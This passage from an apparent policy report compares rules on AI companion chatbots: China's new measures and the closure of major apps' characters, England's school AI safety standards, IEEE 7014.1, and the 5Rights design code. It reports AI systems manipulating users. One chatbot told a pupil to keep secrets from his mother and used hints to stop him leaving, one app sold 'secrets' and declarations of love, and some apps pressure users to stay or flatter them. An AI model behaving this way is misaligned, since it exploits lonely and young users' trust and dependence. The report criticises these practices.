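The largest companies closed their custom AI characters without waiting for an order. Tencent removed them from its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao (about 345 million monthly users) and Alibaba's Qwen (about 166 million) followed on 15 July. *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务* (Li, 2026) cites an industry source who said the companies had not finished the new safety assessments. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, which kept its companion business running but separate from its main assistant.

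Users had less than two weeks' notice. In ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), 24-year-old Li Linlin says she cried for days over an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words. Yang Shuming learned of the closure four days after finishing the AI imitation of her boyfriend, and felt she had lost him again. Article 20 requires notice before a service ends, but it doesn't set a minimum notice period or require providers to help attached users through the closure. Since the law treats dependence as dangerous, it should have included support for users who were already dependent.

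Officials have mostly acted against sexual content and weak age checks. *拟人化互动服务之变* (Nandu N Video, 2026) reports that a district regulator in Hangzhou had the app EchoMe withdrawn for changes after journalists found that it and several other apps let users skip the teenage mode. A commentator quoted there says that Shanghai's regulator has removed 14,000 AI characters that broke the rules. On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month campaign on protecting minors online, which covers suggestive AI characters and includes checks on how easily children can leave minor mode (Peng, *AI伴侣乱象调查续*, 2026). The reported actions are removals, summonses and orders to make changes, and none appears to be a fine for fostering dependence.

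After a Beijing Daily reporter exchanged more than ten messages with a character on Xingye, the app displayed a notice that a file had recorded "some new secrets", possibly about the user, and charged the equivalent of 4 yuan to open it. A record of the character's declaration of love cost about 2 yuan. Xingye is the Chinese version of Talkie, one of the apps that De Freitas and colleagues found pressuring users to stay. The two apps brought in about 35% of their parent company's revenue in the first nine months of 2025.

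Excessive dependence is harder for an official to identify than a sexualised character, which is recognisable from one picture. The official has to decide how much dependence is too much. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, told Nandu N Video that operators have no numerical standard for "inducing addiction" or for when a user's emotions require a human to step in.

### The cost of watching for distress

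An operator cannot find the few users in danger without examining everyone's conversations. Article 13 requires operators to protect privacy while doing so, but doesn't explain how. The final text no longer requires them to assess each user's emotions, but they must still respond to extreme emotion and signs of overdependence, so they will probably run much the same software as they would have under the draft.

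Mistakes matter more here than in research because an alarm can lead to a call to the user's family. As with the detectors of emotional reliance, real cases are so rare that most alarms could be false, and most calls would then concern people who were not in danger. Some families would learn about an AI lover, an affair or an illness. Users who expect such a call may stop mentioning suicide, which would defeat the purpose. Article 13 reduces this risk by limiting calls to clear statements of intent, and the human check in the draft would have reduced it further.

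The intimate material is also tied to real identities. Zhong found that apps such as EVE and MoMood now ask adults for their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. The measures require encryption, let users copy and delete their chats, and forbid operators to share those chats with third parties without consent or a legal basis. In Legal Daily's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), the law professor Zhang Li recommends that companion robots process data on the device wherever possible. A phone could also check messages for danger on the device and send data to the company only if it found a clear threat.

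The measures also control political speech. Article 8 forbids chatbots to generate content that incites subversion of state power, violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that reject its own. Article 11 requires training data to reflect the same values. These rules can interfere with emotional support. Suppose a widow tells a companion chatbot that her husband died because local officials concealed an outbreak. The operator cannot check her story, and the chatbot might spread a rumour by agreeing with her, so the safest reply for the operator is to change the subject, even though she wants someone to listen.

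The political clauses restrict what the chatbot generates, not what users type. But operators must keep logs and cooperate with inspections by several agencies, including the police. The final text removed the draft's duty to report users who posed a serious safety concern, which is an improvement for privacy.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with the earlier New York and California laws. Xin argues that the American laws let users choose their relationship with the AI and intervene only in extremes such as suicide, while China recognises that users are vulnerable and builds social values into the technology. Recognising this vulnerability allows China to protect lonely adults, but it also gives the state a say in which relationships are good for people. Some users distrust the state's motives. ABC News reports a widespread suspicion that the rules are meant to push women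 towards having children, although the measures don't mention births.

Another country could copy the rule on leaving without copying any of the political rules. The duty to detect distress carries a risk in any country that adopts it, because a company or government can take software that searches private chats for despair and make it search for something else.

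## Standards for schools in England and for engineers

The Department for Education expects AI products used in English schools not to change how they respond when a pupil tries to end a conversation. This resembles China's rule on leaving a conversation, but it is not in any statute. It belongs to a set of product safety standards, which are guidance for companies that sell to schools. IEEE, an engineers' association best known for its Wi-Fi standards, published recommendations on companion-like AI in June 2026, which are also voluntary. However, a contract, a court or a regulator can give a voluntary standard some of the force of law.

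### What the department expects of a product

The first edition of the Department for Education's standards, *Generative AI* (2025), had no separate standard on pupils' emotional lives. The current edition, *Generative AI* (2026), dates from 19 January 2026 and adds standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. Chantler-Hicks reports in *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress* that Bridget Phillipson, then education secretary, referred to high-profile cases that had raised fears of a link between unregulated chatbots and self-harm. Davies (2026) points out in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the changes also reflect what pupils had asked for in a consultation.

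The table separates the standards on conduct from those on filtering and monitoring. It leaves out the standards on cognitive development, which mainly require a tutor to give hints before answers.

| Standard | Main expectations | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Block harmful material throughout a conversation, with adjustments for age and special needs | Content |
| Monitoring and reporting | Log prompts and replies; alert staff to harmful material and worrying disclosures | Supervision by staff |
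| Emotional and social development | Do not pose as a person, cultivate a relationship or prolong a session; set time limits | Conduct, with some supervision |
| Mental health | Detect distress, direct the pupil to human help and, where appropriate, alert the school | Conduct, with some supervision |
| Manipulation | Do not flatter, mislead, pressure or frighten users, or design interactions to prolong use | Conduct |

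The English rules on human-like presentation are stricter than New York's. A product should use phrases such as "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data" and avoid "I think". New York's legislators dropped a similar ban on "I". A product should also avoid any name, avatar or character that could make it seem like a person. However, the English rules allow role-play that is short, educational and clearly marked on the screen. A history class could therefore interview a simulated Abraham Lincoln for twenty minutes, which New York's law appears to forbid.

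The standard on memory is also more flexible than New York's. A product may remember what a pupil typed, such as a note about dyslexia, if this directly supports learning. Exceptions like this are easier to write for schools than for a general-purpose assistant on a teenager's phone, because an inspector can compare what a school product did with the lesson it was meant to support.

If Ewan's school had bought his chatbot, nearly everything it did would have fallen short of the standards. The department gives "You shouldn't mention this to anyone else" as an example of a reply to avoid, and the chatbot gave Ewan similar advice about his mother. Its message about lunch invited him to talk about his feelings, but under the standards a product should not start conversations on personal subjects. Its hint about the next chapter would also fail, because it came in response to his attempt to leave.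 The product should have had a time limit that only a teacher or administrator could lift, although the department does not say how long it should be.

The manipulation standard addresses flattery separately from human-like presentation. This is sensible because Cheng and colleagues found that a neutral tone did not reduce the harm from sycophancy. A tutor that never used "I" could still call a pupil's every idea brilliant. The ban on "I" has weaker support because Kim and colleagues did not test first-person speech separately.

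Under the mental health standard, products should respond to distress in language that is "non-validating and non-pathologising". The department presumably means that a chatbot should not confirm a pupil's belief that life is hopeless, or tell her that she has a disorder. But "validating" can also mean acknowledging that somebody is upset, so a supplier that read the phrase literally might build a tutor that gives a crying child a list of telephone numbers without acknowledging the child's distress.

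### Watching pupils in order to protect them

The standards that discourage intimacy also require a good deal of surveillance. A product should look for signs of distress, such as more use at night, repeated refusals to end a session, or statements that nobody will help. It should also monitor how often pupils share personal matters and report on every pupil's use. If it finds patterns that suggest dependence, it should notify the designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection.

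This arrangement has an advantage over China's, under which an operator may call a family even if no employee has read the chat. A safeguarding lead is trained for the work, may already know the pupil, and can talk to him before deciding whether to involve his parents. In Ewan's case, a report that he was confiding in a chemistry tutor every night would have given an adult a reason to ask how he was settling in.

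The drawback is false alarms. If 1,000 pupils each sent 20 messages a day and the software wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, the lead would receive 20 false alarms daily. The department's preference for patterns and repeated disclosures over single remarks should reduce that number. The department also limits who may see the data and what they may use it for, and says that reports to teachers on personal engagement should not directly reveal what pupils wrote. But pupils who know that the school's tutor reports on them may confide in an unmonitored chatbot instead.

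### How a purchase gives the standards force

The department addresses the standards mainly to developers and suppliers. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Schools*, the government describes them as safeguards that AI developers "must meet". But they are guidance and contain no penalty for companies that ignore them. A supplier that breaks a standard may also break data protection or online safety law, but those laws contain little about whether an AI tutor may call itself a pupil's friend.

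Schools have firmer duties because they must follow statutory safeguarding guidance. The edition that took effect on 1 September 2026 covers AI in more detail than its predecessor, according to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*. Peters (2026), in *KCSIE 2026*, explains that the new edition creates no completely new safeguarding duty but makes clear that schools should consider the risks of AI. A head teacher who bought a chatbot without asking how it treats pupils could struggle to defend the purchase if something went wrong.

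That gives the school a reason to ask the supplier, before signing, how the product meets each standard. The school can then write the answers into the contract. If the tutor later responded to "goodbye" by offering one more puzzle, the school could demand a correction without proving that any pupil had been harmed. If the supplier refused, the school could end the contract under its agreed terms. The standards also expect suppliers to have a complaints procedure that resolves safety problems quickly.

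Most suppliers build their products on a model that a larger company trained. The department recognises this, but holds the supplier responsible for assuring that the whole product meets the standards. A small firm can instruct the model not to use "I" and can add a timer. It has much less influence over whether the developer trained the model to seek approval, so if the model is sycophantic, the most practical option may be to choose another one.

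Schools also have limited means of checking what suppliers tell them. Teachmate (2026), which makes a platform for teachers, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had worked with the department to develop the standards. Oak National Academy, which provides lesson materials, likewise says that its tools do more than the department asks (Urquhart, *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*). Both statements may well be accurate, and both suppliers' tools mainly help teachers rather than talk to children. But a school cannot learn from a supplier's own table how a pupil-facing tutor behaves after a month of use. Davies suspected in January that many tools in or near classrooms did not yet meet the new expectations.

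The EDDS Institute, which audited ten education platforms, made a similar criticism in evidence to Parliament. It argued that checking paperwork does not show whether a product works safely in real conditions, and called for independent audits of how systems behave.

If a product fails and a school stops using it, other schools may never find out. The government proposes to address this through certification. Kenney (2026) first reported the plan in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*, and the department opened a consultation on 10 November. According to Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, the department would run the scheme itself and might make participation a legal requirement if too few companies joined. A single certificate could then replace thousands of separate enquiries by schools.

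It is less clear how much the scheme will examine relationships. Lucas traces the proposal to a report on companies' failures to comply with data protection rules, and the scheme covers some products, such as record-keeping systems, that do not converse with children. However, Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) quotes a requirement that products "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", and reports that the scheme would cover AI tutors. Certification will add much more to supplier declarations if the department tests products in long conversations instead of reviewing documents.

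Suppliers also need to know how the standards apply in borderline cases. The department is working with the University of Oxford on a public collection of practical examples. The university's *Call for Submissions* invites imagined products and conversations for the collection. California's law would benefit from a similar collection.

A week after the consultation opened, Tes reported the education minister Paul Waugh's position under the headline *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). The department's standards, however, cover chatbots and personal tutors. This apparent conflict makes the future of school chatbots harder to predict. The two positions are compatible if Waugh meant general-purpose assistants, but a supplier would want written confirmation of that.

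### The IEEE standard on emulated empathy

IEEE 7014.1-2026 is a standard for people who design AI systems. It covers general-purpose AI that companies market as a partner, companion, assistant or "co-pilot" and that appears to understand how users feel.

IEEE approved the project on 21 March 2024 and the finished text on 12 February 2026 (IEEE, 2026). A working group of around 70 people drafted it, according to the Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*. The lab's director, Andrew McStay of Bangor University, chaired the group. IEEE opens such groups to anyone and has them work by consensus, with a ballot before approval. Openness lets critics and company employees debate the text together, which tends to make the standard practical. It can also weaken the wording, because a recommendation has to satisfy people with very different interests.

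The standard rests on the distinction between weak and strong empathy, which *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) explains. A system with weak empathy detects a person's emotional state and responds to it without feeling anything. Strong empathy, the human kind, adds feeling, solidarity and a sense of responsibility. In emulated empathy, a system displays the signs of strong empathy but has only the weak kind. When Ewan wrote that he ate lunch alone, a system could have used weak empathy to recognise that he was lonely and suggest a lunchtime club. If it had replied that it hated to think of him sitting there, it would have been emulating strong empathy.

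McStay thinks the British government could use this distinction to define "intimate functionalities". In June 2026 the government announced that it would ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots, but it did not define the phrase. He proposes that it mean any design that makes a system look as though it cares, which would cover ChatGPT as well as apps that advertise girlfriends. This matters because in his and Vian Bakir's survey of 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions, 78% named ChatGPT as a tool they used, and only about 5% gave romance or sex as a reason.

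The definition identifies the right products but does not specify what they should stop doing. By McStay's own account, every general-purpose assistant tuned to sound warm meets it, and nobody wants to restrict all of them equally. The definition also misses hints such as "Before you go, I have one more idea", which display no empathy. A regulator would also need the standard's more specific recommendations.

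The standard for engineers makes 29 recommendations. The Emotional AI Lab summarises the advice on deception as being open about the machine's nature and limits, and not deceptively imitating real people. Designers can explain weak empathy when a user signs up, repeat the explanation in long sessions, and mark replies that simulate support. On sycophancy and nudging, designers should not exploit users' emotions or flatter them to keep them engaged, and should design for wellbeing instead of time spent on the app. On emotional entanglement, they should look for early signs of dependency and guide distressed users towards human help. Products should protect children and other vulnerable users by design. A separate section on intimate and sexual interaction deals with consent and age verification. The standard also covers "ghostbots", which imitate the dead.

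Several of these remedies would disclose facts that many users already know. In McStay and Bakir's survey, 77% of the teenagers knew that AI cannot feel. Explaining weak empathy might help the remaining quarter, but it probably would not protect them from flattery. The advice on sycophancy and dependency therefore seems more valuable than disclosure, although it is harder to follow.

IEEE 7014.1 is a recommended practice, which uses "should" to describe what IEEE prefers, whereas a full IEEE standard uses "shall" to set requirements. A company can adopt 20 of the 29 recommendations and truthfully say that it has drawn on the standard. Nobody appears to certify products against IEEE 7014.1, so customers have only a company's word that its app follows it. An independent auditor could still use the recommendations as a checklist, but would first have to define phrases such as "early signs of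 dependency" in measurable terms.

### A code about process

The 5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code* is a process standard, meaning that it sets out the steps a company should take and the questions it should answer when it builds a system that affects children. It applies to every kind of AI, including systems that don't hold conversations. 5Rights, a charity founded by the British peer Beeban Kidron, published the code in March 2025 with help from lawyers, academics, children and two directors of IEEE's standards organisation.

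The code has nine stages: preparation, intentions, data, development, deployment, monitoring, transparency, user reports and redress, and "retiring and moving on". People with the right skills and enough authority to act must carry out the work and be able to show that they did.

The last stage is unusual because most chatbot laws concentrate on products that people are still using. If a company planned to close a companion character with 40,000 teenage users, its team might first find out how many of them talk to the character daily, since those users are the most likely to be distressed. It could then set a notice period long enough for them to prepare, stop the character from pleading with them to follow it to another product, and let them keep a copy of their chats. It would also have to decide what happens to the stored memories and who replies to a teenager who writes in despair on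 the final day. Afterwards, the team's records would show who chose the notice period and why. Users of Doubao and Qwen in China, who had less than two weeks' notice, would have benefited from such a plan.

A process standard adapts well to unforeseen products, but it lets the company decide which risks are acceptable. A team could complete all nine stages, record that its chatbot sometimes discourages children from leaving, judge that risk acceptable and release the chatbot. California's risk assessments have the same weakness. 5Rights Foundation presents the code as voluntary for now and as a basis for future regulation.

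### When a voluntary standard begins to bind

A family that sues an operator for negligence has to show what a reasonably careful company would have done. A published standard can help because it is evidence that experts had identified the danger and suggested a remedy. The Emotional AI Lab recommends that courts use IEEE 7014.1 this way. Suppose Ilse's companion app made her depression worse in 2027. Her lawyer could point out that written advice to look for signs of dependency had been available to engineers since June 2026, and ask what the operator had done in response.

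Showing that hardly any company followed the advice would not necessarily protect the operator. In a well-known 1932 case, an American court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugboat owners supplied them. The judge reasoned that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. But a court could also find that a company took reasonable care without following a particular standard, and no court appears to have relied on IEEE 7014.1 yet.

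Regulators can act sooner. McStay concedes that a standard "counts for little" until regulators refer to it in codes of practice, purchasing requirements or guidance, and says his group is already briefing parliamentary groups and regulators in Europe. A regulator that cites a standard saves years of drafting, but it also adopts the standard's vague phrases and depends on a private body to keep the text up to date. IEEE allows up to ten years before a standard needs revision, whereas OpenAI rewrote its rules for teenagers within nine months. A regulator would do better to adopt particular recommendations, with examples and a review date, than to tell companies to follow the whole document.

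All these routes work poorly for the product Ewan used. He downloaded a consumer chatbot, so his school had no contract with the operator and no right to inspect anything. His mother could not have negotiated terms even if she had known about it. The English standards can still apply when a pupil logs in to a school account on his own phone at home, but not when he opens a different app. They may even encourage him to switch, since most children in Kim and colleagues' experiment preferred a warmer chatbot.

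App stores are the closest thing to a bulk buyer of consumer chatbots. Apple and Google could require companion apps to meet a published standard before listing them, much as a school can before signing a contract. But unlike a school, which pays for the products it chooses, an app store earns a share of the subscriptions those apps sell.
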